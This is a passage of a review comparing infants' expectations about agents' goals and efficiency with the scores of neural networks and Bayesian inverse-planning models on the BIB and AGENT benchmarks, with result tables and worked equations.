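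All of this assumes that longer looking reflects a violated expectation, which psychologists have disputed for decades. Some critics think the effects come from small, noisy samples. Others argue that infants respond to visible features such as colour, brightness or motion. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025) note that some researchers also question how much voluntary control young infants have over their eye movements.

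Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the first two objections by combining 76 studies of 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. The studies covered infants' expectations about both objects and agents. For each one, the researchers calculated two differences in looking time:

violation effect = unexpected outcome − expected outcome

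novelty effect = expected outcome − last familiarization trial

Infants looked an average of 2.13 seconds longer at the unexpected outcome than at the expected one, and 1.70 seconds longer at the expected outcome than at the last familiarization trial. The second difference measures the response to visual novelty alone, because the expected outcome looks new but fits what the infant should expect. The standardized effects, 0.290 and 0.239 respectively, did not differ significantly.

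The violation effect is therefore small but unlikely to be just noise. Kunin and colleagues found that it was smaller in studies with older infants, while the novelty effect did not vary with age. Infants who lost more interest during familiarization showed a larger novelty effect, but not a larger violation effect. If the violation effect were only a response to visual novelty, one would expect the same factors to influence both effects. The researchers conclude that unexpectedness and visual novelty influence looking independently.

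Part of this evidence is weaker than it appears, because the novelty effect is measured from the last familiarization trial. An infant who has lost interest looks only briefly at that trial, which makes the novelty effect larger almost by definition but doesn't change the violation effect. The age difference doesn't have this problem, although it's slightly odd that older infants, who presumably know more, respond less to violations.

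Publication bias may also have inflated the violation effect, because studies without a clear result are less likely to be published. The researchers found signs of this bias with one test but not with another. Their data include the infant experiments on BIB, so their analysis isn't fully independent support for those results.

The idea that novelty and surprise separately influence looking time helps explain BIB's Multi-Agent result. The new agent's novelty could have masked any surprise at the familiar agent's choice, so we can't tell from the looking times whether infants had an expectation about the new agent.

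Another way to test for visual novelty is to show infants the same events after different experiences. In "sticky mittens" studies, infants too young to grasp objects wear mittens that let them pick up toys. *Exploring infant action processing* (Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, 2026) reports that infants with this training look longer when an actor reaches for a different target, while infants without it do not. Both groups see the same event, so its appearance alone can't explain the difference.

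It is less clear what the mittens teach. Training might give infants a feel for reaching, but it also shows them what happens when a hand touches a toy. In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2023) reviewed two decades of research on infants who cannot yet reach, and noted that some studies found these infants can expect efficient, goal-directed reaching even without training.

Infants' expectations also depend on what they have seen an actor do. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo et al., 2023) found that three-month-olds could learn that a person was reaching for either a particular object or a particular place, and did not assume in advance that the goal was an object. This finding is hard to explain as a simple attraction to new movements. It also suggests that the preference for objects that 11-month-olds showed on BIB may develop during the first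 year.

Even if infants form expectations, these may not be about goals. *What do infants understand of others' action* (2014) argues that "action understanding" is a label for several mechanisms of association and prediction. Csibra similarly objects that infants in the toy-swap test may merely associate the actor with the object, and this objection applies equally to BIB's Goal-Directed Task.

This explanation doesn't work for the Efficient-Agent Task, because the agent reaches the same object in both outcomes. The main alternative is that infants find roundabout paths more interesting. Gergely and colleagues ruled this out with their control group, for whom the jump had never been necessary. BIB's Inefficient-Agent Task could also have ruled it out, but infants' responses in the two tasks did not differ significantly. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants expect even a previously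 inefficient agent to become efficient in a new setting. That is plausible, but a general interest in roundabout paths would produce the same result.

The order of the tasks may help distinguish the two explanations. In the earlier version of the paper, Stojnić and colleagues report that the 23 infants who saw the efficient agent first looked 3.62 seconds longer at its inefficient path than at its efficient one, compared with 0.42 seconds for the inefficient agent. Gergely and colleagues found the same pattern. Among the 22 infants who saw the inefficient agent first, the differences were 1.50 seconds for the efficient agent and 2.73 seconds for the inefficient one. A general interest in roundabout paths wouldn't easily explain why the order mattered, but the groups are small and the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

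## How neural networks scored

The neural-network scores on BIB and AGENT date from 2021 to 2024. Most come from fairly small networks trained on the benchmarks' own videos. The scores show what such networks could learn from those videos, but they are a poor guide to how well the AI systems of 2026 would do.

### Training sets and held-out trials

Both benchmarks train networks only on expected outcomes, but they differ in how new the test is.

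BIB has one fixed training set, the 28,000 background episodes, and none of its test tasks appear in it.

| Background task | Episodes | What a network can learn | What changes at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 10,000 | How agents move and get around barriers | There are two objects, or the barriers change |
| Two objects next to the agent | 10,000 | An agent keeps choosing the same object | The agent has to cross the grid |
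| One object, several agents | 4,000 | A new agent can take over | There are two objects, and the new agent appears only in the test trial |
| Agent behind a green barrier | 4,000 | The key and lock remove the barrier | The barrier surrounds the object |

Gandhi and colleagues trained their networks on 80% of these episodes and used the rest to check what they had learned. The behaviour-cloning networks predicted the remaining episodes well, with average squared errors between 0.02 and 0.05. An error of 0.01 means missing the agent's next position by about two pixels in a frame 200 pixels wide. These networks had therefore learned the background tasks, and when they fail BIB's test tasks, it is mostly because they don't generalize.

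AGENT's training set includes every type of trial in its test set. To make the test harder, Shu and colleagues also train models on only part of that training set.

| Regime | Training trials | Test trials |
|---|---|---|
| All | Every type in all four scenarios | New trials of the same types |
| G1 | One scenario, without one of its types | The missing type |
| G2 | Three scenarios | The fourth scenario |

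The G3 and G4 regimes are even stricter. In G3, a model trains on only one type and is tested on the other types in that scenario. In G4, it trains on only one scenario and is tested on the other three.

### BIB's first three networks

Gandhi and colleagues based their networks on ToMnet. Each one compresses the eight familiarization trials into a character embedding, then combines it with the current frame to predict what happens next.

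BC-MLP uses behaviour cloning to predict the agent's next action. It picks 30 moments at random from the familiarization trials (100 at test), encodes the frame and the agent's action at each moment, and averages the results, which discards their order. BC-RNN also predicts the next action, but it uses a recurrent network to read the steps of each trial in order before averaging over the eight trials. Video-RNN reads the trials similarly but predicts the whole next frame as a 64-by-64-pixel image.

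The table gives each network's pairwise accuracy as a percentage. Anything between about 47 and 53 is consistent with guessing.

| Task | Video-RNN | BC-RNN | BC-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 |
| Multi-Agent | 50.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Inaccessible Goal | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| Efficiency: path control | 99.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Efficiency: time control | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
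| Efficiency: irrational agent | 50.1 | 56.5 | 73.8 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental: inconsequential barrier | 77.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 62.9 | 56.8 | 47.1 |

None of the networks passed the Preference Task, BIB's version of Woodward's toy swap. The two recurrent networks did not use the agent's earlier choices. In about 70% of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, a prediction that is right only about half the time.

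BC-MLP did worse than guessing because it had learned where the agent goes instead of which object it goes to. If it expected the agent to return to the old place in a share *p* of the trials, and so got those wrong, and guessed in the others, then

50% × (1 − *p*) = 26.3%, so *p* ≈ 47%

BC-MLP may not have worked in quite this way, but the figure gives an idea of how strong the mistake was.

These failures are surprising, since all three networks had trained on thousands of episodes in which an agent kept choosing the same object in varying positions. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that trial length is the cause. The training trials are short because the objects are right next to the agent, and a recurrent network may struggle to infer a preference from the longer test trials.

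That doesn't explain BC-MLP's failure, because BC-MLP doesn't process sequences, but a related problem might. In a short trial, almost any randomly chosen moment shows the agent beside its preferred object, while in a long trial most moments show the agent still on its way there.

BC-RNN may also have learned preferences less well in the first place. Stojnić and colleagues trained each of the three networks five times from different random starting points. In the background task with two objects, BC-RNN's error was about ten times as large as BC-MLP's. Gandhi and colleagues had found equal errors for the two networks, so the gap may depend on the details of training.

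The same weakness explains the chance-level scores on the Multi-Agent Task, since a network that doesn't learn what an agent prefers can't attach the preference to that agent. The networks did better on the Inaccessible Goal Task, but Video-RNN still often predicted that the agent would head for the enclosed object. Stojnić and colleagues doubt that its success on this task reflects an understanding of goals, because it failed the other two.

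The networks did best on efficiency. All three nearly always gave an inefficient path a higher surprise score, even when it took no longer than the efficient one. But only BC-MLP distinguished much between rational and irrational agents. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to find the shortest path and expected it even of agents that had never taken it.

The networks' scores on the instrumental tasks fell as the key became more important. With no barrier, they almost always correctly predicted that the agent would go straight to the object. When a barrier blocked the way, so that fetching the key made sense, they scored between 47.1% and 62.9%. Gandhi and colleagues point to the background episodes as an explanation. In these episodes, the agent sits in a small enclosure with the key, and few frames show it walking to the key or the lock, so the networks had little training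 in predicting those steps.

### New objects and a third dimension

BIB also has one test set with objects and agents that do not appear in the background episodes and another with three-dimensional versions of the scenes. Gandhi and colleagues tested Video-RNN on both.

| Task | Original | New objects and agents | 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 47.6 | 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Multi-Agent | 50.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
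| Inaccessible Goal | 74.0 | 61.7 | 40.0 |
| Efficiency: path control | 99.2 | 98.5 | 66.3 |
| Efficiency: time control | 99.9 | 96.9 | 75.4 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 50.1 | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 99.7 | 93.0 | Not available |
| Instrumental: inconsequential barrier | 77.0 | 66.0 | Not available |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 62.9 | 59.7 | Not available |

Video-RNN's efficiency scores changed little with new shapes, so it had not simply memorized how particular shapes move. But its score on the Inaccessible Goal Task fell by 12 points, which suggests that this skill was less general.

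The 3D scores are harder to interpret. Gandhi and colleagues think a network that predicts pixels has trouble following movement in depth. If so, the drop in the efficiency scores comes mainly from poor vision and doesn't show that Video-RNN understood efficiency any less.

The researchers also tried offline reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from recorded behaviour together with rewards. BIB doesn't provide rewards, so they created one based on the agent's distance from its object. They describe the results as similar to those of behaviour cloning, but the network scored only 45.1% on the time control, where both behaviour-cloning networks scored 99.1%. It scored 90.3% on the path control. BIB scores surprise by the worst-predicted step, so a longer trip gives a network more chances to make a large error. The time control removes this advantage, which probably explains the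 lower score.

### ToMnet-G on AGENT

Shu and colleagues built ToMnet-G by extending ToMnet to three-dimensional scenes. Instead of the flat grid that ToMnet takes as input, ToMnet-G uses a graph with one node for each agent, object and obstacle. Each node holds its item's category, colour and a box that marks its position and size. A graph neural network passes information between the nodes, and the rest of ToMnet-G uses the updated agent node to form the character embedding and predict the agent's path. In the main experiments, the positions come directly from the simulator, so ToMnet-G doesn't have to recognize anything in an image.

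| Trial type | All | G1: type held out | G2: scenario held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Equal effort throughout | .57 | .50 | .37 |
| 1.2 Nonpreferred object harder to reach at test | 1.0 | .90 | .95 |
| 1.3 Preferred object harder to reach in familiarization | .67 | .63 | .63 |
| 1.4 Both of these differences in effort | 1.0 | .88 | .88 |
| 2.1 Obstacle removed | .95 | .90 | .35 |
| 2.2 Obstacle out of the way | 1.0 | .75 | .60 |
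| 2.3 Smaller obstacle | .95 | .45 | .75 |
| 2.4 Different type of obstacle | 1.0 | .90 | .68 |
| 2.5 Familiar path passes through a wall | 1.0 | .05 | .85 |
| 3.1 Screen hides an obstacle or empty space | .93 | .58 | .63 |
| 3.2 Hidden obstacle does or does not explain the path | .87 | .77 | .80 |
| 4.1 Equal effort at test | .82 | .48 | .55 |
| 4.2 Less preferred object harder to reach at test | .97 | .48 | .95 |
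| Overall | .90 | .65 | .71 |

When trained on every trial type, ToMnet-G scored .90 overall, nearly matching the .91 of a single adult, but its scores were much less even across types. On Type 1.1, the trial most like Woodward's, it scored .57, which with so few pairs is little better than guessing. It scored perfectly on Types 1.2 and 1.4, which Shu and colleagues attribute to a simpler pattern in which the agent always avoids the harder obstacle at test. Across trial types, ToMnet-G's scores had a correlation of only .06 with adults' scores, so it did not tend to score lower on the types where adults did.

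Holding out part of the training set lowered the overall score to .65 or .71. In the G1 regime, ToMnet-G scored only .05 on Type 2.5, which means it nearly always gave a higher surprise rating to the agent getting past a wall than to the agent walking through it. Yet in the G2 regime, with even less training on efficiency trials, it scored .85 on the same type.

A plausible explanation is that the G1 network, which trained only on the other efficiency trials, learned to predict a straight walk every time. In many of those trials, the obstacle has disappeared or moved aside by the time of the test, so the agent can walk straight to the object. The G2 network trained on the other scenarios, in which agents often have to get over obstacles at test.

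Type 4.2 shows the same reversal, with .48 in G1 and .95 in G2. The G1 network had trained only on Type 4.1, where both objects take equal effort to reach, so it could not learn that agents avoid a harder obstacle. The G2 network could learn this from the Goal Preferences scenario. A G1 network trains on a single scenario and a G2 network trains on three, which also helps to explain why ToMnet-G did slightly better overall with a whole scenario missing than with one type missing.

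Shu and colleagues identify two main difficulties for ToMnet-G. It predicts paths badly in unfamiliar physical layouts, and it doesn't reliably infer effort and rewards that depend on the scene's objects and physics. A network that has only learned to match certain layouts with certain paths has no measure of effort to apply when the wall is lower or has a door in it. The researchers conclude that training from scratch on AGENT alone is not enough, and suggest building in some knowledge of planning and physics or training on other data first.

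Gandhi and colleagues criticize AGENT's held-out sets for differing only in minor ways from the training sets. That seems too harsh, because the differences were large enough to remove most of ToMnet-G's advantage over guessing.

ToMnet-G may still be the only neural network with published scores on AGENT. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) report in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* that nobody else had evaluated a model on it by then. They had wanted to, but AGENT came without code for the benchmark or the models, and they could not reproduce the results from the AGENT paper alone.

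### Transformers and graphs on BIB

Researchers have made more attempts at BIB. At least three later networks use transformers, which can relate any part of their input directly to any other part instead of processing it one step at a time.

The earliest is the video transformer (VT), which Alice Hein and Klaus Diepold presented in 2022 in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*. They report that it matches infants' intuitions more closely than the recurrent networks do. VT predicts both the next frame and the agent's coordinates. For the coordinates, it relies on BIB's metadata files, which list the position, shape and colour of everything in each video's scene.

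In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (2024), Li, Yasuda and colleagues tested a transformer that uses only pixels. It predicts the next frame from one randomly chosen familiarization trial and the test frames so far. Its training included BIB's background tasks and twelve new ones.

Bortoletto and colleagues took the opposite approach with IRENE, a network that receives no images. They used the metadata to turn each frame into a graph whose links describe the relative positions of the things in it. A graph network summarizes each frame, and a transformer then summarizes each familiarization trial.

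For each task, the table compares these networks' scores with the best score among the first three. VT's scores come from Bortoletto and colleagues.

| Task | Best of first three | VT | Li and colleagues' transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.3 | 80.8 | 73.7 | 48.5 |
| Multi-Agent | 50.3 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible Goal | 81.6 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 85.8 |
| Efficiency: path control | 99.2 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 98.1 |
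| Efficiency: time control | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 73.8 | 34.1 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 99.7 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Instrumental: inconsequential barrier | 78.2 | 91.9 | 57.3 | 52.4 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 62.9 | 64.2 | 21.4 | 83.5 |

VT's exact scores are uncertain. Li and colleagues report 82.1% with a blocking barrier, 18 points higher than Bortoletto and colleagues report. For the Inaccessible Goal Task, Li and colleagues give 89.8% in their text but 78.9% in their table. Both groups report about 80% on the Preference Task and chance performance on the Multi-Agent Task.

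Scores improved most on the Preference Task. VT and the pixel transformer usually predicted that the agent would follow its preferred object to a new place, which none of the earlier networks did. Li and colleagues credit the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates the elements of its input to one another. IRENE also has an attention mechanism but scored at chance, so attention alone isn't enough. Hein and Diepold found that VT tends to exploit quirks of its training data, which makes its high score less reassuring.

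VT and the pixel transformer did no better than guessing on the Multi-Agent Task, while IRENE scored well above chance. Bortoletto and colleagues report that IRENE improved on Video-RNN's 50.3% by 48.9% in relative terms, or about 25 percentage points. A second table in their paper gives IRENE's score as 79.4%.

It is odd that IRENE can match preferences to agents when it seems unable to identify which object an agent prefers. In one of Bortoletto and colleagues' experiments, a version of IRENE that received only the links between neighbouring things scored 98.2% on the Multi-Agent Task and 99.7% on the comparison between rational and irrational agents, but just 31.7% on the path control. This version usually rated the efficient path as more surprising, so it is not clear why it would rate a rational agent's detour as surprising. The two high scores may therefore have little to do with preferences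 or efficiency.

On the instrumental trials, IRENE's scores rose when the barrier blocked the object and fell in the other two scenarios. Bortoletto and colleagues see this as progress, because a network that always predicts the agent will go straight to the object does well in those two scenarios without taking barriers into account. That is a fair point, but IRENE scored only 52.4% when the barrier was inconsequential, so it did little better than chance at predicting whether the agent would use a key it didn't need.

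The pixel transformer scored 21.4% with a blocking barrier because its predicted frames show the green barrier fading before the key reaches the lock. Li and colleagues think the model learned to predict the fading after a certain number of frames, and at test the agent takes longer to fetch the key.

### Which background tasks helped

Bortoletto and colleagues also trained IRENE on every combination of BIB's four background tasks. Its score on the Preference Task stayed within about two points of the original whichever combination they used, so a lack of training on preferences was evidently not the problem.

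IRENE's Multi-Agent score fell to near chance with most combinations of training tasks. It stayed high only if IRENE had trained on both the episodes with two objects and those with several agents. BIB was designed to require networks to combine knowledge from separate tasks, and this result is the best evidence that one did. However, the result was fragile, because the score fell to near chance again when IRENE trained on these two tasks and the green-barrier episodes but not on the episodes with one object and one agent.

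Leaving the green-barrier episodes out of training raised IRENE's average on the instrumental trials from 71.5% to 80.4%, even though the training then included no examples of a key opening a lock. The average rose because IRENE improved in the scenarios where the agent should ignore the key, which outnumber the one where the agent should use it.

### A toy swap with a passive object

Li and colleagues introduced their transformer along with a new version of Woodward's experiment that includes movement without a goal. A spinner turns in the middle of the grid. In one condition, a shape near the spinner starts moving by itself and always reaches the same one of two objects. In the other, the shape moves only after the spinner hits it. The two objects then swap places, and a grey square hides how the shape starts to move.

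An observer should expect the self-propelled shape to follow the object to its new place, but should not expect this of the shape that the spinner knocked into motion. The transformer, which had scored 73.7% on BIB's Preference Task, scored 40.8% on the agent part of this task and 53.5% on the passive-object part. Therefore, either its prediction that agents follow objects did not carry over to a scene with a different layout, or that prediction did not depend on whether the shape was acting on its own.

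In another pair of new tasks, the transformer was right 97.5% of the time about an agent that had seen its goal object move to another room, but only 2.4% of the time about an agent that had not seen the move. It almost always predicted that the agent would go where the object was, so the high score on the first task would be misleading on its own.

### Comparisons with infants

Stojnić and colleagues compared the first three networks with the 11-month-olds in their second experiment. They put the infants' looking times and the networks' prediction errors on a common scale, then calculated how far each network was from the infants across the six tasks.

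| Observer | Distance from infants |
|---|---|
| Video-RNN | 0.297 |
| BC-RNN | 0.319 |
| BC-MLP | 0.492 |
| An observer that is never more surprised by one outcome than the other | 0.143 |

An observer with no expectations matched the infants better than any of the networks did. However, the measure penalizes any observer that responds consistently, because infants' looking times vary so much that their average response to most tasks is close to zero. In the Efficient-Agent Task, the networks responded in the same direction as the infants but more strongly, which worsened their scores.

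The infants expected the agent to pursue an object, but none of the networks predicted this. All of the networks did predict that an efficient agent would stay efficient, as the infants expected.

The two studies of these networks disagree about what the networks predicted for agents that had been inefficient. Gandhi and colleagues say that the networks predicted that even irrational agents would take the shortest path. Stojnić and colleagues say that the networks predicted efficient action only from agents that had acted efficiently before. The studies used different pairs of videos for this comparison, which may explain some of the disagreement.

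Bortoletto and colleagues argue that IRENE's predictions generally match infants' expectations on four of the six tasks. Infants showed a clear difference in looking time on only one of these four, the Efficient-Agent Task, and the earlier networks also matched them on it.

### Pretrained vision and video models

These networks learned about agents mainly from generated videos of simple shapes. Current vision-language and video models have trained on far larger and more varied sets of images and video, one of the remedies Shu and colleagues proposed. A limited search found no published score for any such model on BIB, AGENT or a close adaptation of Woodward's or Gergely's experiments, though some may exist. In their 2025 overview, Treger and Ullman describe the work on BIB as using approaches such as transformers and Bayesian models, and do not mention any large pretrained model.

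*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) uses the violation-of-expectation method to test a pretrained video model's grasp of physics. The test scenes come in pairs that differ in a single event, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen comes out again. The model had not trained on videos from any of the benchmarks used. Success on such tests wouldn't settle how a model would do on BIB, because the ball's path depends only on physics, while both outcomes in BIB's Preference Task are physically possible.

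The missing tests would not be very difficult to run technically. A video model that predicts what comes next already produces the prediction errors that BIB uses to measure surprise. A vision-language model may not, but researchers could show it the familiarization videos and ask for a surprise rating from 0 to 100, as Shu and colleagues did with adults.

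## How inverse-planning models scored

Inverse-planning models did far better than neural networks on both benchmarks. Shu and colleagues built one for AGENT, called BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built another for BIB. Both teams wrote into their models the assumptions that agents pursue objects and take short routes, whereas the networks had to learn this from videos.

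### BIPaCK: planning in a rebuilt scene

BIPaCK starts from a list of the agent, objects and obstacles in a scene, with their positions and sizes. From this list it rebuilds the scene in a physics engine, a program that calculates how solid bodies move. The copy is approximate because this engine differs from the one that generated AGENT's videos and represents the scene with simple shapes.

The model then proposes many hypotheses about the agent. Each one assigns a reward *r* to every object and a set of weights *w* to the forces the agent needs in order to move. For each hypothesis, a planner searches for the path Γ with the highest utility:

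U(Γ) = Σ_g r_g · I(Γ ends at object g) − Σₜ w · fₜ

The indicator *I* is one if the path ends at object *g* and zero otherwise, and *f*ₜ is the force needed for step *t*. This is Liu and colleagues' reward-minus-cost formula, with cost measured as physical effort.

Suppose a blue object is behind a high wall and a red one is on open floor, and reaching the blue one takes 12 units of effort and the red one 6. If the blue object is worth 10 and the red one 7, their utilities are −2 and 1, so the planner goes to the red one. If the blue object is worth 15, its utility is 3 and the planner jumps the wall. An agent that jumps the wall is therefore evidence that the blue object is worth 15 rather than 10. The planner can also stay put, which has a utility of zero, so an agent that gives up is evidence that neither object is worth the effort of reaching it.

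Next, BIPaCK compares each planned path Γ̂ with the path the agent took during familiarization. The further apart they are, the less likely the hypothesis:

P(Γ | hypothesis) ∝ e^(−β · D(Γ, Γ̂))

*D* is the distance between the two paths after dynamic time warping, and β controls how heavily the model penalizes a mismatch. For example, let β be 0.2 and suppose the agent goes to blue. The hypothesis that the agent prefers blue predicts a path at a distance of 1 from the agent's path, and the other hypothesis predicts a path to red at a distance of 10. Their likelihoods are proportional to e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 and e^(−2) ≈ 0.14. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, the probability that the agent prefers blue is now about 86%.

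BIPaCK then plans a path through the test scene under each hypothesis and averages the distances from the agent's new path. If the distances are again 1 and 10, the surprise ratings are

agent goes to blue: 0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × 10 ≈ 2.3

agent goes to red: 0.86 × 10 + 0.14 × 1 ≈ 8.7

The unexpected outcome gets the higher surprise rating. BIPaCK uses AGENT's training videos only to learn which rewards, costs and physical settings are generally plausible. Its planner and its assumption that agents pursue objects are built in.

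### BIPaCK's scores

BIPaCK's pairwise accuracy was .96 after training on every type of trial. It was .94 both when Shu and colleagues held out one type of trial (G1) and when they held out a whole scenario (G2). The drop of .02 is about ten of the 480 test pairs, so it could easily be due to chance, whereas ToMnet-G fell from .90 to .65 and .71. All three BIPaCK scores are higher than a single adult's .91.

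BIPaCK did worst on Type 2.3, in which a smaller obstacle replaces the original one and the agent either makes a lower jump or repeats its earlier, higher one. This is probably because the two jumps look so similar that a small error in the reconstructed scene can change which one the model rates as more surprising.

Suppose the lower jump peaks at 1.5 units and the higher one at 3.5. If BIPaCK's planner predicts a jump that peaks above 2.5, the wasteful higher jump will be closer to the prediction, and BIPaCK will rate it as less surprising. In Type 2.1, where the obstacle disappears, the planner can make much larger errors without reversing the ratings, because walking and jumping are so different.

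One limitation of BIPaCK is that it measures surprise by how much the agent's path differs from the planned path, not by how much effort the agent wastes. An agent that found an easier route than the planner did would therefore count as surprising.

### The hierarchical Bayesian model

Unlike AGENT, BIB includes inefficient agents, so an observer has to learn how efficient each agent is. BIPaCK assumes that every agent plans well, but the model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infers each agent's efficiency along with its preferences.

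The model is hierarchical because it makes inferences at several levels. The top level contains prior assumptions about agents in general. The second contains one agent's preferences and efficiency, which stay the same across trials, and the third contains that agent's goal in a particular trial. The goal the model infers in each familiarization trial therefore changes its estimate of the agent's preferences and efficiency, which changes what it predicts in the next trial.

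An agent's preferences are a list of probabilities θ, one for each object. These probabilities have a Dirichlet prior, the kind of distribution Rabinowitz and colleagues used to generate ToMnet's agents. In the version for BIB, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this prior flat, so every set of preferences is equally plausible before familiarization. The agent's efficiency β has an inverse-gamma prior, which covers all positive numbers.

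In each trial, the agent picks a goal according to its preferences, after the model has removed any objects that barriers enclose.

The model then calculates *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally afterwards. The agent chooses its actions with the probabilities

π(a | s) = e^(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ e^(β · Q(s, a′))

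This is called a Boltzmann policy. It makes serious mistakes less likely than minor ones, and β determines how much less likely. The table shows what it predicts for an agent in the open with an object six squares to its right.

| Next step | Extra cost | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 12.5% | 38% | 97% |
| Diagonally up and to the right | 0.83 | 12.5% | 17% | 1.5% |
| Up | 1.41 | 12.5% | 9% | 0.1% |
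| Left | 2 | 12.5% | 5% | Below 0.01% |

An agent with a β of zero moves at random, while one with a β of 5 almost always takes the direct route. The model can therefore learn from a few trips whether an agent is efficient.

### Inferring the goal while the agent moves

The same policy lets the model infer a goal before the agent arrives. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of goal *g* after several moves is

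P(g | moves) ∝ P(g) · π(a₁ | s₀, g) · π(a₂ | s₁, g) · …

Consider again the toy swap in which the agent starts at (5, 1), its preferred blue object is now at (8, 6), and red is at (2, 5). As before, eight choices of blue during familiarization give it a 90% chance of being the next goal. In the unexpected outcome, the agent's first step is diagonally up and to the left. If β is 5, an agent heading for red would take this step 49% of the time, since going straight up is just as efficient. An agent heading for blue would take it only 0.8% of the time. The probability that the goal is red therefore rises from 10% to about 88%:

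0.1 × 0.49 / (0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.008) ≈ 0.88

After another step in the same direction, it is above 99.9%. The model has changed its mind well before the agent reaches red.

### Three kinds of surprise

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measure surprise in three ways. One is how far the probabilities of the possible goals move from where they were at the start of the test trial. This uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in all the probabilities:

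change in goal = max over t of ½ Σ_g |Pₜ(g) − P₀(g)|

When the agent switches to red, the probability of blue falls from 0.9 to almost 0 and the probability of red rises from 0.1 to almost 1. The total variation is therefore about 0.9, compared with about 0.1 if the agent goes to blue.

Another measure applies the same calculation to the agent's efficiency. It detects when an agent that has always taken short routes suddenly takes a long one, even if its goal is obvious. The last measure compares the probability of the agent's most puzzling move, given everything before it, with the probability of the opening scene. This should help when no goal or level of efficiency explains what the agent does.

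A logistic function turns each measure *x* into a plausibility between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the three results:

plausibility = p_goal × p_efficiency × p_observation

If any one of them is close to zero, the total is too. An agent is therefore implausible if it takes a perfect route to the wrong object or an inefficient route to the right one.

Both versions of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues print the logistic function as 1 / (1 + e^(wx + b)), with a weight *w* of −11.81 and a bias *b* of 5.96 for the change in goal. This appears to have the sign reversed, because it would give a plausibility of 0.99 to the switch and 0.01 to the repeated choice. The standard form makes sense of the numbers:

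p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wx + b)))

For the switch, *wx* + *b* is −11.81 × 0.9 + 5.96 ≈ −4.67, which gives a plausibility of about 0.01. For the repeated choice it is about 4.78, which gives 0.99. The same calculation works for the other BIB tasks that involve preferences.

| Outcome | Probability beforehand | Change in goal | Goal plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar agent goes to its preferred object | 90% | 0.1 | 0.99 |
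| Familiar agent goes to the other object | 10% | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Familiar agent goes to the other object because its preferred one is enclosed | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| New agent goes to either object | 50% | 0.5 | 0.51 |

The new agent falls almost exactly in the middle, as the Multi-Agent Task requires.

### Near-perfect scores on BIB

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their model only with BIB's first three networks. The model also scored higher than the later transformers and graph networks on six of the nine tests. The networks' best scores were slightly higher on the path control, the time control and the instrumental trials with no barrier, where an observer can do well by expecting efficient movement.

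The right-hand column of the table gives the inference that should matter most for each test, judging by how the model works.

| Task | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Inference that should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 | Which object the agent prefers |
| Multi-Agent | 99.2 | Whose preference it is |
| Inaccessible Goal | 99.7 | Which objects the agent can reach |
| Efficiency: path control | 94.9 | How long the best route is |
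| Efficiency: time control | 97.2 | How long the best route is |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 96.6 | How efficient this agent usually is |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | Whether the agent needs the key |
| Instrumental: inconsequential barrier | 97.0 | Whether the agent needs the key |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 99.7 | Whether the agent needs the key |

The score of 96.6% for irrational agents is among the most impressive, because the model has to learn from eight trials that a particular agent wastes effort. The Multi-Agent task requires a similar inference about preferences. The model can make both inferences because it estimates θ and β separately for each agent, starting from the prior each time.

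It's slightly odd that a model with a built-in planner does worst on the path control, where the agent repeats a path that has become too long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps some of the old paths are only a little longer than the new best route, which would barely change the model's estimate of β.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect that no single measure of surprise would be enough. The measure of goal change can't detect anything if there is only one object, and the measure of efficiency change can't detect an efficient trip to the wrong object. This reasoning is convincing, but they left experiments that remove one measure at a time to future work, so it's unclear how much each measure contributes, or whether the measure of puzzling moves could account for most of the model's performance alone.

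### Scene data and pixels

The models received different information, started with different knowledge and were tuned on different data, so these scores don't establish that inverse planning infers goals better than a neural network.

In the main experiments on AGENT, BIPaCK and ToMnet-G had the same information. Both got the positions of everything in the scene directly from the simulator, so ToMnet-G's errors on the held-out trials did not come from trouble recognizing objects in an image.

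The comparison is much less even on BIB, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model gets the exact position of every object and barrier from the data files that accompany the videos, while BIB's first three networks had to work from pixels. Those networks could have failed to identify an agent's preference because they lost track of small shapes, and an inverse-planning model would also do badly if it received the wrong positions.

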